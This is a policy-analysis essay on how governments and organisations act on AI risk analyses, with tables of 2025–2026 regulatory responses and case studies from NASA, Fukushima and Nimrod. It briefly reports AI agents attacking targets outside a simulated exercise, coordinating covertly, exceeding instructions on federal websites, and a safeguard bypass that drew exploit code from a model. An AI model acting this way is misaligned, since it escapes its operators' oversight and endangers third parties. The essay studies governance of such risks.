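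Amodei answered that these were ordinary business and predated his call for the industry to slow down. He also argued that Anthropic can raise standards across the industry much more effectively if it is among the leaders. In his view, this spending supports the company's safety strategy, although it would also make sense for a company without one.

Anthropic's spending on automated research is the hardest to reconcile with its threat models, because the company names automated research as a danger and is paying to bring it closer. Karnofsky points out that AI might also greatly accelerate safety research, so some of the money could advance safety as well as capability. How much it helps safety depends on how the company divides the extra research capacity between the two, and no framework sets that division.

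Anthropic acknowledged in October that the speed of AI progress could itself become an important risk. In response, it added a goal to its roadmap to publish a policy proposal by 15 January 2027 on how governments could influence the pace of development. It has promised to explain why if it does not publish one.

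## Do governments act on AI threat models?

Governments can make rules that bind every developer, while a company's promise covers only its own models. Since 2023, governments have responded to warnings about AI several times. US officials using existing powers sometimes acted within days. Legislatures have been slower, and no US law yet gives officials a specific power to block a dangerous model.

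| Analysis or warning | Government response | Time between them | Did a public incident come first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert report to California's governor, June 2025 | State law on frontier AI, September 2025 | About three months | No |
| Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | US executive order on voluntary testing, 2 June | Eight weeks | No single incident |
| Amazon's report on a way around Claude Fable 5's safeguards, June 2026 | US export controls, 12 June | Days | No |
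| US review of GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Release to about 20 approved customers, 26 June | Review came before the launch | No |
| OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in, 21 July 2026 | Voluntary accord with six companies, September | About ten weeks | Yes |
| The same disclosure | California's lawsuit against OpenAI, 16 November | Almost four months | Yes |
| News of the Medicare breach, September 2026 | Australian plans for a crackdown, by November | About two months | Yes |
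| Private warning about weaknesses in widely used cryptography, late 2026 | US call to speed up replacement, 2 December | Not public, but apparently short | No |

In five of the eight cases, no single public incident preceded the government's action. Four of those five mainly concerned hacking or code-breaking, where a company can demonstrate the danger on real software or with mathematics. Biological weapons, the threat companies have analysed most, played a smaller part. Quartz lists biology among the abilities that drew officials' attention to Sol, alongside coding and cybersecurity.

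### What the rules require

| Rule | What it requires | Can it stop a release? | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | Reports on very large training runs and safety tests | No | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| California's SB 1047, 2024 | Safety plans, audits and the ability to shut a model down | Yes, if the risk was unreasonable | The governor vetoed it |
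| California's SB 53, 2025 | Published frameworks, reports on new models, incident reports | No | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act, 2025 | Similar duties, with faster incident reports | No | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Risk assessment, safeguards, security, incident reports | Yes | The EU has had powers to enforce it since August 2026 |
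| US executive order, June 2026 | Nothing, because testing is voluntary | No | In force |

President Biden's order of October 2023 used computing power as a stand-in for danger. Developers had to tell the government about any model whose training used more than 10²⁶ operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. A common estimate is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × pieces of text

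Parameters are the numbers that make up a model. Training a model with a trillion parameters on 15 trillion pieces of text would take about 9 × 10²⁵ operations, just below the threshold.

A developer can estimate how much computing a training run will use before it begins, whereas nobody can calculate in advance how much a model will help a novice. But the amount of computing used in training is a weak indicator of what a model can do. Bengio and colleagues report that recent improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training, including letting a model compute for longer while it works on an answer. A limit on training computing doesn't count that extra computing.

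President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. The previous government had wanted such reports, but his considered the order a burden on innovation. The timing was due to the change of government after the election, not to any new finding about the risks.

California's legislature went further than Biden in 2024. SB 1047 covered models that passed the same computing threshold and cost more than $100 million to train. It would have forbidden developers to release any that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones could be just as dangerous. This was a reasonable criticism of the threshold, but several large AI companies had also lobbied against the bill, so he may have had other reasons too.

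Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. Their June 2025 report emphasised transparency, as did SB 53, the law he signed that September. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework, publish a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The complaint that OpenAI broke this law with GPT-5.3-Codex has not led to a publicly known fine.

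New York's law had a similar history. The version that passed the legislature in June 2025 would have banned releases that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that removed the ban and brought the text close to California's.

The European Union kept a power to intervene. Its AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. Developers can follow the code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. The European Commission can demand information, test a model, impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, and restrict or withdraw a model from the market. It gained these powers only on 2 August 2026, so any investigation would have had little time to lead to a penalty.

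The laws have already changed what companies write down. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to satisfy both California and the EU. It covers incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage, which is far less harm than the company's Preparedness Framework addresses. It also covers harmful manipulation, such as election interference, which the EU code includes but the Preparedness Framework does not. But OpenAI describes its work on manipulation as "exploratory" and expects monitoring after release to work better than tests beforehand. So this part of the law has added a threat to the document but little that could delay a launch.

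### The order that took Fable 5 offline

Anthropic's warnings about Mythos Preview in April 2026 made US officials more worried about AI and hacking. Trump was due to sign a broad executive order on 21 May but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects". *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that he changed his mind after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders. The government had considered a review period of 90 days, according to the legal news site Mondaq, but the order he signed on 2 June allowed up to 30 days.

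The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* invites developers to let the government test a powerful model before they give it to other trusted partners. Officials were to design classified tests of hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are powerful enough to be covered. The resulting cutoff works like a company's capability threshold, except that outsiders can't read it. The order explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing.

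Ten days later, on 12 June, the US government used a different power, export controls, to bar all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic had launched that week. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the ban as the first known US use of export controls of this kind.

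The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the method got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic gave other models the same tasks, several weaker ones found the same flaws, and every model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If this account is accurate, the marginal risk was close to zero.

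Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but outside experts were also unconvinced. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) quotes Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, who reviewed Amazon's analysis and found no risks beyond those of other public models. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no specifics about the danger. Officials may have had information they could not share, but outsiders cannot assess it.

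Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported method in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary coding. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after a review (*Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Miller, 2026), and Fable 5 returned the next day with the new classifier. This is strong evidence that a government can change a release, but much weaker evidence that the change made anyone safer.

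OpenAI faced a milder version of the same pressure. On 26 June, it released GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 government-approved customers. OpenAI said it had limited the release at the government's request and did not want such a process to become "the long-term default". It also said Sol did not cross its own risk threshold, presumably the Critical level, since it already treated Sol as High in cybersecurity. The government therefore asked for a restriction that OpenAI's framework did not require.

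By July, officials were deciding who could use the newest models, according to a CNBC report that ChinaTechNews republished as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). A White House official denied that the government approves releases. A request is legally different from a required approval, but a company that has just seen a rival's product become unavailable for more than two weeks is unlikely to treat a request as optional.

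### What the evaluation institutes can change

Two government bodies specialise in testing frontier models: the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). They test by agreement with the companies, and neither can block a model, so any order to stop has to come from someone else.

Government testing has led AI companies to change their safeguards. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT agent that could have let an attacker take over a user's session. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. The same month, Anthropic reported that government testers had found a universal jailbreak, and that the company had redesigned part of its safeguards in response instead of blocking that one method. Both companies confirmed that the testers' findings caused the changes, so these cases are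 better evidence than most claims of influence.

It is harder to show that an institute's test changed a release decision. CAISI evaluated Sol, and Quartz reports that OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions. But officials were already concerned about Sol's abilities, and the public record does not show what they would have done if the result had been different. CAISI also tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards, and Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. That assessment probably helped Anthropic get the controls lifted. But if the original safeguards were already so strong, it is unclear why the government imposed the controls.

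The UK institute has found problems but has not prevented a launch. Its testers saw Astra attack targets outside a simulated exercise, and OpenAI released the model anyway. The institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the June launch, but British users still lost access to the model under the American order.

In September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK AI Security Institute until US officials had reviewed them. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reported that the administration wanted to secure American systems first. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quoted a blunter reason: "Because they're American companies". An institute that depends on voluntary access can lose it for reasons unrelated to the quality of its work.

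### How governments responded to the incidents

In August, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face break-in. At the end of September, his office announced that it had served a subpoena (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, California Attorney General's Office, 2026). On 16 November, he sued OpenAI in San Francisco (*California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, Barmann, 2026).

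The California attorney general's announcement, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by "knowingly" developing and testing models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) also describes accusations of deceptive safety claims. Laws against public nuisance and deception are much older than SB 53, so a state can sue an AI company without waiting for a law about AI. No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true.

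If the case depends on what OpenAI knew, its threat models could become evidence. A company that described a danger in writing and didn't address it may look worse in court than one that never considered it. This gives companies a reason to act on their threat models, but also to write vaguer ones.

The break-in also changed OpenAI's position on regulation. The company had opposed California's SB 53 before it passed (*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, Constantin, 2026), but in August it asked the state to amend the law "to expand safeguards" (*OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, Chen, 2026).

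Information Age reported that, by November, Australia's government was planning tighter control of AI companies. The Medicare breach seems to be the main cause of the plan, which is not yet a binding rule.

In Washington, Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord at the end of September. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). These are among the weakest parts of the companies' frameworks. The president's new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, began work in October with a 120-day deadline. It told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

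On 3 December, the task force and the companies set deadlines for four of the accord's goals. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, and the deadlines for control standards and board reviews fall in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The accord is still nonbinding (*Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, Political Wire, 2026). The auditors could make a real difference if they can see internal test results and publish what they find, but a company could meet the December deadline by hiring a firm and showing it very little.

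Neither the accord nor the task force can be attributed to the break-in alone, because OpenAI's agents had also gone beyond their instructions on federal websites and congressional elections were approaching.

### Three bills and a warning about cryptography

Congress has found it harder to act. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). One would have required incident reports and outside audits. *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) argued that Congress had almost no chance left to pass anything before the elections.

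By 4 December there were three major bills, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ mainly in how far they go:

- The FRONTIER Act relies on independent organisations to check models and sets no binding federal safety standards.
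- The MONITOR Act also uses independent checkers, but a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal use as well as before release. Officials could also limit how fast capabilities grow.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to addressing the dangers that OpenAI's July tests exposed, because the other frameworks and laws mostly start to apply when a model is released. The Act has one Republican backer, and none of the bills has passed.

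That same week, the government moved much faster on another warning. On 2 December, the NSA urged the operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch to newer forms of encryption. Hashim and colleagues link this to disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic, which had by then told the government that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies' joint public statement came only on 5 December, so officials may have had longer to prepare than the public dates suggest. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was valid, according to The Record.

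The US government had already published a remedy in 2024, when it released its first post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. The companies say the new weaknesses do not affect these standards. The NSA only had to bring forward a planned change. Nobody has a comparable remedy for an AI model that might help a novice make a weapon or might hide its abilities during tests.

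The NSA was also clearly responsible for the networks it was addressing. The June order on AI, by contrast, assigns the design of its testing framework to the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA, in consultation with several other offices. Experts can check a mathematical weakness, but they still disagree about how to interpret an uplift trial. The switch also didn't threaten any company's product launch, and OpenAI and Anthropic supported it and brought forward their own switches.

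Political ease cannot be the whole explanation, because the same government took Fable 5 offline within days at great cost to an American company. Officials already had the authority they needed in both cases, which probably explains the speed better than the strength of the analysis does, since the evidence was disputed for Fable 5 but not for cryptography. Officials could give a sensible instruction on cryptography because a remedy was already known, whereas they had to improvise on Fable 5.

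The contrast between the NSA's call and the unfinished AI bills is also smaller than it looks. Urging people to replace their encryption is far easier than passing a law, and replacing it will take much longer than a week. If old encryption is still widely used years from now, the two cases will look more alike than they do today.

### Whether to wait for better evidence

Bengio and colleagues call the underlying problem an "evidence dilemma". AI develops quickly, while evidence about its risks emerges slowly. If governments act too early, they may entrench rules that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

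Governments have good reasons to wait. Biden's computing threshold would have become outdated as developers found other ways to improve their models. The Fable 5 order was based on thin evidence, and because of it users lost a product and then got back a version that refused more harmless requests. Such mistakes also hurt defenders, who use the same models to find and fix flaws. Around the time of the June order, the White House argued in a post quoted by the law firm King & Spalding that overseeing AI models would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation". Stamos said that restricting American models would help China.

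But the events of June also undermine the case for waiting, because officials intervened even without a law, under rules that companies could not read in advance. Representative Lori Trahan, who wrote the FRONTIER Act, objected that the administration was choosing who got access company by company, with "No law. No process. No oversight." Even Anthropic, which had just lost its newest models, repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that the administration had finalised its testing framework in August but still had not published it.

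Reporting rules are less risky to adopt early than bans, which can keep a useful model off the market for years if they are badly chosen. A bad reporting rule mostly wastes some staff time. Reporting rules also produce the evidence that governments say they are waiting for. Australia might have learned of the Medicare breach well before September if there had been a duty to report serious incidents promptly. Even people who doubt the more extreme threat models can therefore easily defend laws like SB 53, although such laws cannot stop a release when the evidence arrives.

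The SAFE AI Act is meant to cover both situations. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as the bill became law, while most of its other measures would take effect after 18 months. The delay would give officials time to write better standards, but 18 months is a long time in this field. OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached its Critical threshold less than 16 months after Anthropic made its first precautionary designation, for Claude Opus 4.

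## Why do organisations set formal risk analyses aside?

In June 2026, OpenAI's staff let a hacking test continue after finding its agents on an improvised message board, although the company's framework treated hacking as a severe risk. Sociologists have studied decisions like this since the 1970s, at space agencies, oil companies, nuclear plants and air forces, and disagree about the cause. People may gradually stop seeing a danger as dangerous, or an organisation may keep its risk policies mainly to satisfy outsiders. Managers may also commission analyses to look rational or protect themselves from blame.

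### How NASA got used to a fault

On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped past the O-rings, the rubber seals between sections of the booster rockets. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had advised against launching below 53°F (12°C). Thiokol's managers, under pressure from NASA, overruled them, and the shuttle launched at 36°F (2°C).

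The sociologist Diane Vaughan found in the archives that NASA had followed its decision process consistently, though she had expected to find that managers had broken the rules. She calls her explanation the normalisation of deviance. Engineers first saw O-ring damage as a departure from the design. They made repairs, the shuttle came back safely, and they concluded that they understood the problem. Some later flights had less damage or none, which seemed to confirm this. Eventually damage was so common that it looked like a sign that the shuttle was working as expected.

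Senior officials knew about the O-ring problem, but they depended on the project's own engineers to analyse it, and each of four levels of review built on the conclusions of the level below. In *System Effects*, Vaughan calls this structural secrecy, meaning that the way an organisation divides its work keeps the people responsible for oversight from seeing how serious a problem is. NASA's safety staff could not run their own tests to challenge the engineers.

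Schedule pressure also mattered, but only for some dangers. NASA always stopped flying to fix a fault that clearly threatened the shuttle, such as a cracked fuel duct, but not to thoroughly study an ambiguous problem that the shuttle seemed to tolerate.

If Vaughan is right, records should show an organisation accepting larger deviations after each uneventful outcome, even when everyone follows the rules. NASA had a second case in 2003, when insulating foam struck the wing of the shuttle Columbia. The shuttle broke up on its return, killing another seven people. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *History As Cause* (2003) found that foam had come off the same part of the fuel tank on 10% of the flights for which there was visible evidence. NASA had come to accept this foam loss too.

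The Challenger inquiry called for a safety office with its own funds and direct authority over safety throughout NASA. NASA created the office, but each space centre kept its own safety staff, funded by the activities they were supposed to check. Vaughan concludes that replacing managers and rewriting procedures achieved little because the organisation otherwise stayed much the same.

Diane Vaughan's theory of the normalisation of deviance explains the years before the Challenger launch better than the night before it. The Thiokol engineers had not come to see a cold launch as normal, and they objected. They lost because they lacked the data to show that the flight was unsafe, and NASA did not require proof of its safety.

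### Policies that exist mainly for outsiders

Meyer and Rowan (1977) argue in *Institutionalized Organizations* that organisations adopt many policies because laws, professions and public opinion expect them, whether or not the policies help with the work. Having these policies brings legitimacy and resources, but following them closely can get in the way of the work. Organisations often respond by decoupling, or separating their formal policies from what people do day to day. Managers leave the work to professionals, set vague goals and avoid measuring results, as when hospitals try to ignore their cure rates.

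None of this has to be dishonest. Meyer and Rowan think that staff and outsiders usually assume everyone is acting in good faith, and that this assumption keeps the organisation running. Inspection threatens that assumption, so organisations keep inspections few and ceremonial.

The theory predicts that decoupling will be most common where results are hard to measure. Buyers and governments can inspect a car, so a carmaker has to control its production closely. It is much harder to judge what a school has achieved, so a school can have impressive policies that barely affect its classrooms. The theory also predicts that organisations in the same field will look more alike on paper than in practice.

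Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell argue in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* that another gap now matters more, in which an organisation follows its policies faithfully but does not achieve what they are for. An AI company could, for example, run every test in its framework and learn little about whether a novice could make a weapon. Where the link between effort and result is this unclear, Bromley and Powell expect organisations to become more complex, to reform themselves constantly, and often to divert resources from their main goals.

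Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a gap is deliberate. *Faking It or Muddling Through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) drew on 359 interviews about 17 multinational companies and found that companies under identical pressures separated policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Where local managers responded without coordination across the company, the gap was sometimes intentional and sometimes emerged without being planned.

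Outside scrutiny only partly closes the gap between what organisations say and what they do. Brandtner (2021) compared what non-profit organisations reported in a survey with five million words from their websites. Evaluation by outsiders kept organisations from embellishing their management practices in public. But many inconsistencies remained, and ratings also led some organisations to play down practices they had.

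### Plans that could not have worked

Lee Clarke, also a sociologist, studied the plans organisations write for disasters they have no real means of controlling. He began after the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground off Alaska in 1989. In *Lee Clarke on the Disaster Response—or Lack Thereof—in the Gulf*, he recounts that the oil industry had claimed it could deal with a spill of 8.4 million gallons within two months. By its figures, 10% of the oil would evaporate or weather away, skimmers would collect 25%, and another 25% would disperse. The rest would reach the shore, where workers would recover 94% of it, leaving 2.5% of the original spill.

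Nobody had ever come close to this. Clarke would call a 20% recovery rate a success, and he knew of no spill on open water where anyone had achieved it. The planners had taken assumptions that worked for small spills in sheltered water and applied them to a huge one. In his 1999 book, *Mission Improbable*, Clarke calls such plans "fantasy documents" and argues that they serve as symbols of control for both the organisation and the public.

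In 2010, while oil was still pouring from BP's Deepwater Horizon well into the Gulf of Mexico, he predicted that there would be no successful clean-up there either. The US government later estimated that skimmers had collected about 3% of the oil and burning had removed about 5%. BP captured roughly 17% at the wellhead, before it entered the sea. Its response plan for the Gulf had listed walruses among the wildlife at risk, although none live there.

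Clarke attributes this to reluctance rather than stupidity. Anyone writing an honest plan for a large spill would have to admit that little could be done, and neither the company nor the regulator wants to announce that. He told Grist that a man came up to him after a conference of regulators and industry staff and admitted, "we kind of have to pretend that we can do something about it".

Guillén (2001) reviewed Clarke's book favourably but thought it left open the important question of whether fantasy documents change nothing or make disasters more likely because people who believe in a plan become less careful. Clarke suggests each in different places, and Guillén suspects the second is right. He also notes that Clarke describes several disasters that realistic planning made less severe, so the theory is not an argument against planning in general. A plan is suspect when it promises results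 far beyond anything the planners have achieved in a test or a real emergency.

### The tsunami estimate at Fukushima

In *Information in Organizations as Signal and Symbol* (1981), Martha Feldman and James March observed that organisations collect a great deal of information that has little bearing on any decision, ignore much of what they have, and ask for more anyway. Organisations also often gather the information that justifies a decision after making it. These habits don't fit the theory that people gather information to choose between options. As the management blog Eight to Late (2012) summarises the argument, collecting information shows that a manager is competent, whether or not the manager uses it.

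A more recent formal model, in *Ignorant Decision Making and Educated Inertia*, reaches a similar result by assuming only that people inside the organisation disagree, not that anyone wants to look clever. Leaders who already have enough support for a change go ahead without studying it, while those who lack support commission a study to win people over, and often fail. Much of the studying is therefore done on changes that are not made.

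Fukushima shows how this can look in practice. The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) ran the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, whose defences assumed a tsunami of about 6 metres. Greenpeace International's *Lessons from Fukushima* reports that a TEPCO team presented a study in 2007 that put the chance of a tsunami of 6 metres or more at 10% over 50 years. If the risk is the same every year, that works out as:

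annual chance = 1 − 0.9^(1/50) ≈ 0.2%, or about one in 475

In 2008, TEPCO calculated that a magnitude 8.3 earthquake off Fukushima would cause a tsunami of nearly 16 metres, according to Japan Press Weekly's *TEPCO was aware of a possible large tsunami in Fukushima* (2011). Executives asked Japan's civil engineering society to study the method but did not order new defences. TEPCO did not give the estimate to the nuclear regulator until 7 March 2011.

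Four days later, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck. Suzuki's *Issues for the Second Independent Accident Investigation* (2026) describes how the tsunami came over the wall and flooded the underground switchboard and the emergency diesel generators. The plant lost the power it needed for cooling, and three reactors melted down. The Yomiuri Shimbun's *TEPCO knew waters could reach 15 meters* (2011) put the wave at 14 to 15 metres, so the estimate TEPCO had set aside was nearly right.

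In Nuclear Engineering International's *TEPCO rebuts media reports about 2008 tsunami predictions*, TEPCO called the calculation a voluntary trial based on severe assumptions "without reasonable wave source models". The calculation used an 1896 earthquake from elsewhere along the coast because no such tsunami had occurred off Fukushima. The scientific uncertainty was real, and Japanese courts later acquitted former executives of professional negligence. The parliament's investigation commission, NAIIC, was much harsher, calling the accident a "profoundly manmade disaster" that people could have foreseen and prevented.

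The uncertainty is a better excuse for not building a huge sea wall than for doing nothing. TEPCO could have made the switchboard room watertight or put spare generators on higher ground while the engineers studied the model. Japan's nuclear safety organisation had also warned, in reports published from 2008, that a 15-metre wave hitting a 13-metre breakwater could knock out all power at a plant of similar size. A request for more study fits Feldman and March's explanation well, but the case does not rule out a simpler one, that executives did not want to pay for protection against an unlikely event.

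### Nimrod and protection from blame

In *The Risk Management of Everything*, the accounting scholar Michael Power (2004) examines what happens when professionals fear blame. He distinguishes primary risk, the harm itself, from secondary risk, the damage to whoever might be held responsible. For an auditor, the primary risk is that a company's accounts are wrong, and the secondary risk is a lawsuit or a ruined reputation.

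Power argued that organisations were spending more and more effort on secondary risk. It is rational for each person to record that they followed the procedure, but when everyone does so, people stop giving frank opinions and their reports become less useful. He gave the example of student references, which became so bland that employers paid consultants for the information the references used to contain. He predicted that new rules on corporate reporting would produce standardised text with "defensive, uninformative wording".

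The loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod two years after the lecture shows how a safety document can become a formality. The aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, shortly after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably reached a very hot pipe, a hazard that had been in the design for decades.

The Nimrod aircraft had a safety case, as OpenAI now recommends for training runs. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, drew it up for the Ministry of Defence between 2001 and 2005. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that BAE had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and about 30% "unclassified" when it presented the work as finished. The ministry's project team did not notice, and QinetiQ, the independent adviser, endorsed the work without checking it properly.

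Haddon-Cave traced much of this to an assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who already believed the aircraft was safe saw the safety case as paperwork. He concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the accident.

The long record of safe flights matches Vaughan's mechanism, and the paperwork is closer to Power's. But Power's theory predicts careful self-protection, and leaving hazards open in the paperwork was a poor way to avoid blame. Complacency better explains why they were left open.

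### Where analyses do bind

In some organisations in the same industries, people act on a warning at once. In the 1980s, researchers at Berkeley studied what they called high-reliability organisations, which ran dangerous operations with very few serious accidents. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), by Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, describes one example, flight operations on American aircraft carriers. Even the most junior person on deck could suspend flights immediately, without asking a superior, and was expected to do so when something looked wrong.

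Critics fairly object that the researchers chose organisations with good records. Others may have had the same habits and suffered accidents anyway. An aircraft carrier crew also repeats the same operation thousands of times and finds out within seconds whether it went well. Companies building a new AI model have much less chance to learn this way.

Licensing gives stronger evidence, because the organisation has to convince somebody outside it. In the United States, a company can't sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts its evidence that the drug is safe and works. Sacks and colleagues (2014) followed 302 applications for new drugs submitted between 2000 and 2012. The FDA approved 151 at the first attempt and another 71 after the companies reapplied. The later approvals took a median of 435 extra days.

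If the drug decisions are classified by the same outcomes as AI releases, 24% of the drugs were delayed and 26% had not been approved by the end of the study. The comparison is loose, because the FDA also turns drugs down for not working well enough, but it still shows how often a binding assessment can delay or block a product. No AI company is publicly known to have abandoned a release because a model crossed a threshold.

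Requiring an analysis by law does not ensure that it influences the decision. Many countries require an environmental impact assessment before officials approve a road, mine or power station. In the United States, the Supreme Court ruled in 1989 that the national law on these assessments imposes a procedure but does not dictate the result, so an agency can accurately describe serious damage and still approve the project. Cashmore and colleagues reviewed studies from several countries in *The interminable issue of effectiveness* (2004) and concluded that the assessments had only a limited influence on whether and how projects went ahead, mainly because they were poorly integrated into the decisions.

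| Setting | Outside body that can refuse | Who can stop work in progress | What happened in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| New medicines in the US | The FDA | The FDA can halt a trial | It refused half of new drugs at the first attempt |
| US nuclear plants | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission | The commission and the operator | It shut the Peach Bottom plant in 1987 after finding operators asleep |
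| Aircraft carrier decks | None | Anyone on deck | Crews use the power routinely |
| Fukushima Daiichi before 2011 | Japan's nuclear regulator | The regulator and TEPCO | Neither acted on the 2008 estimate |
| Nimrod before 2006 | None outside the Ministry of Defence | The ministry and the air force | The fleet kept flying |
| Frontier AI in the US, 2026 | None with a specific legal power | Company leaders | Companies paused some work, and export controls took Claude Fable 5 offline |

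The settings where risk analysis affects decisions share several features. The organisation has to show that going ahead is safe, so weak evidence counts against proceeding. Someone without a stake in the schedule can refuse or stop the work, and has done so before, which makes the threat of a refusal believable. Clarke, who is sceptical of most disaster plans, thinks airlines plan well, partly because pilots can report problems anonymously without fear of punishment.

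The Fukushima accident shows that a regulator with these powers can still fail. The Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident (2026) blames "homework style" regulation, in which the authority sets tasks and treats a plant that completes them as safe. An operator regulated this way has little reason to volunteer an alarming risk estimate that the authority did not ask for. The alternative is to set an objective, such as protecting residents in an accident, and let the operator decide how to meet it.

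Regulators can also hand their power to the companies they regulate. American officials let Boeing's staff do much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The officials kept a formal veto throughout, but they depended on Boeing's analysis when exercising it, much as NASA's senior officials had depended on their engineers' analysis.

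### Do the theories fit AI companies?

Vaughan's theory closely matches OpenAI's behaviour before the Hugging Face break-in. Staff saw warning signs in May and June 2026, and nothing terrible followed either time. The leaders who dealt with the July outage did not know that agents were coordinating, which is a direct example of structural secrecy. However, the process took weeks at OpenAI and years at NASA. Over such a short period, inexperience may explain OpenAI's behaviour as well as normalisation does.

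When companies describe revisions to their frameworks, they fail to mention weakened commitments more often than strengthened ones. Meyer and Rowan's concept of decoupling explains this difference, because an organisation that maintains a policy for an outside audience has reason to be quieter about loosening it. Vaughan's concept of structural secrecy does not explain the difference, though Zhu points out that it can explain why a company's account misses individual changes, since the people who write the account describe the broad themes they had in mind.

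This evidence is useful, but it concerns what companies tell the public. A company could announce a revision selectively and still fully follow the new text.

Other evidence on decoupling is mixed. The frameworks share a common form, as Meyer and Rowan would expect, and customers can't easily inspect severe risks. But a purely ceremonial policy should cost little to follow, and Anthropic's first classifiers were expensive to run. Test results also influenced which models got them.

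Bromley and Powell's version fits Anthropic's experience better. Its biological tests did not settle whether its models were dangerous, and its early rule on frequent testing diverted effort from better tests, as Bromley and Powell would predict. They also predict constant reform, and Zhu counts nine versions of Anthropic's policy and five of xAI's. Some of those revisions would have been necessary anyway because the models were changing so fast.

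Clarke's test is whether a plan promises more than the organisation behind it has ever achieved. OpenAI's 2023 aim of learning to control superintelligent AI within four years fits that description, since nobody knew how to do it. Anthropic, by contrast, dropped its promise of security against foreign states and acknowledged that such security was out of reach for now. A company writing fantasy documents would have kept the promise and described some impressive measures. Anthropic's admission was roughly the kind Clarke wanted from the oil industry, though it did not make the models any harder to steal.

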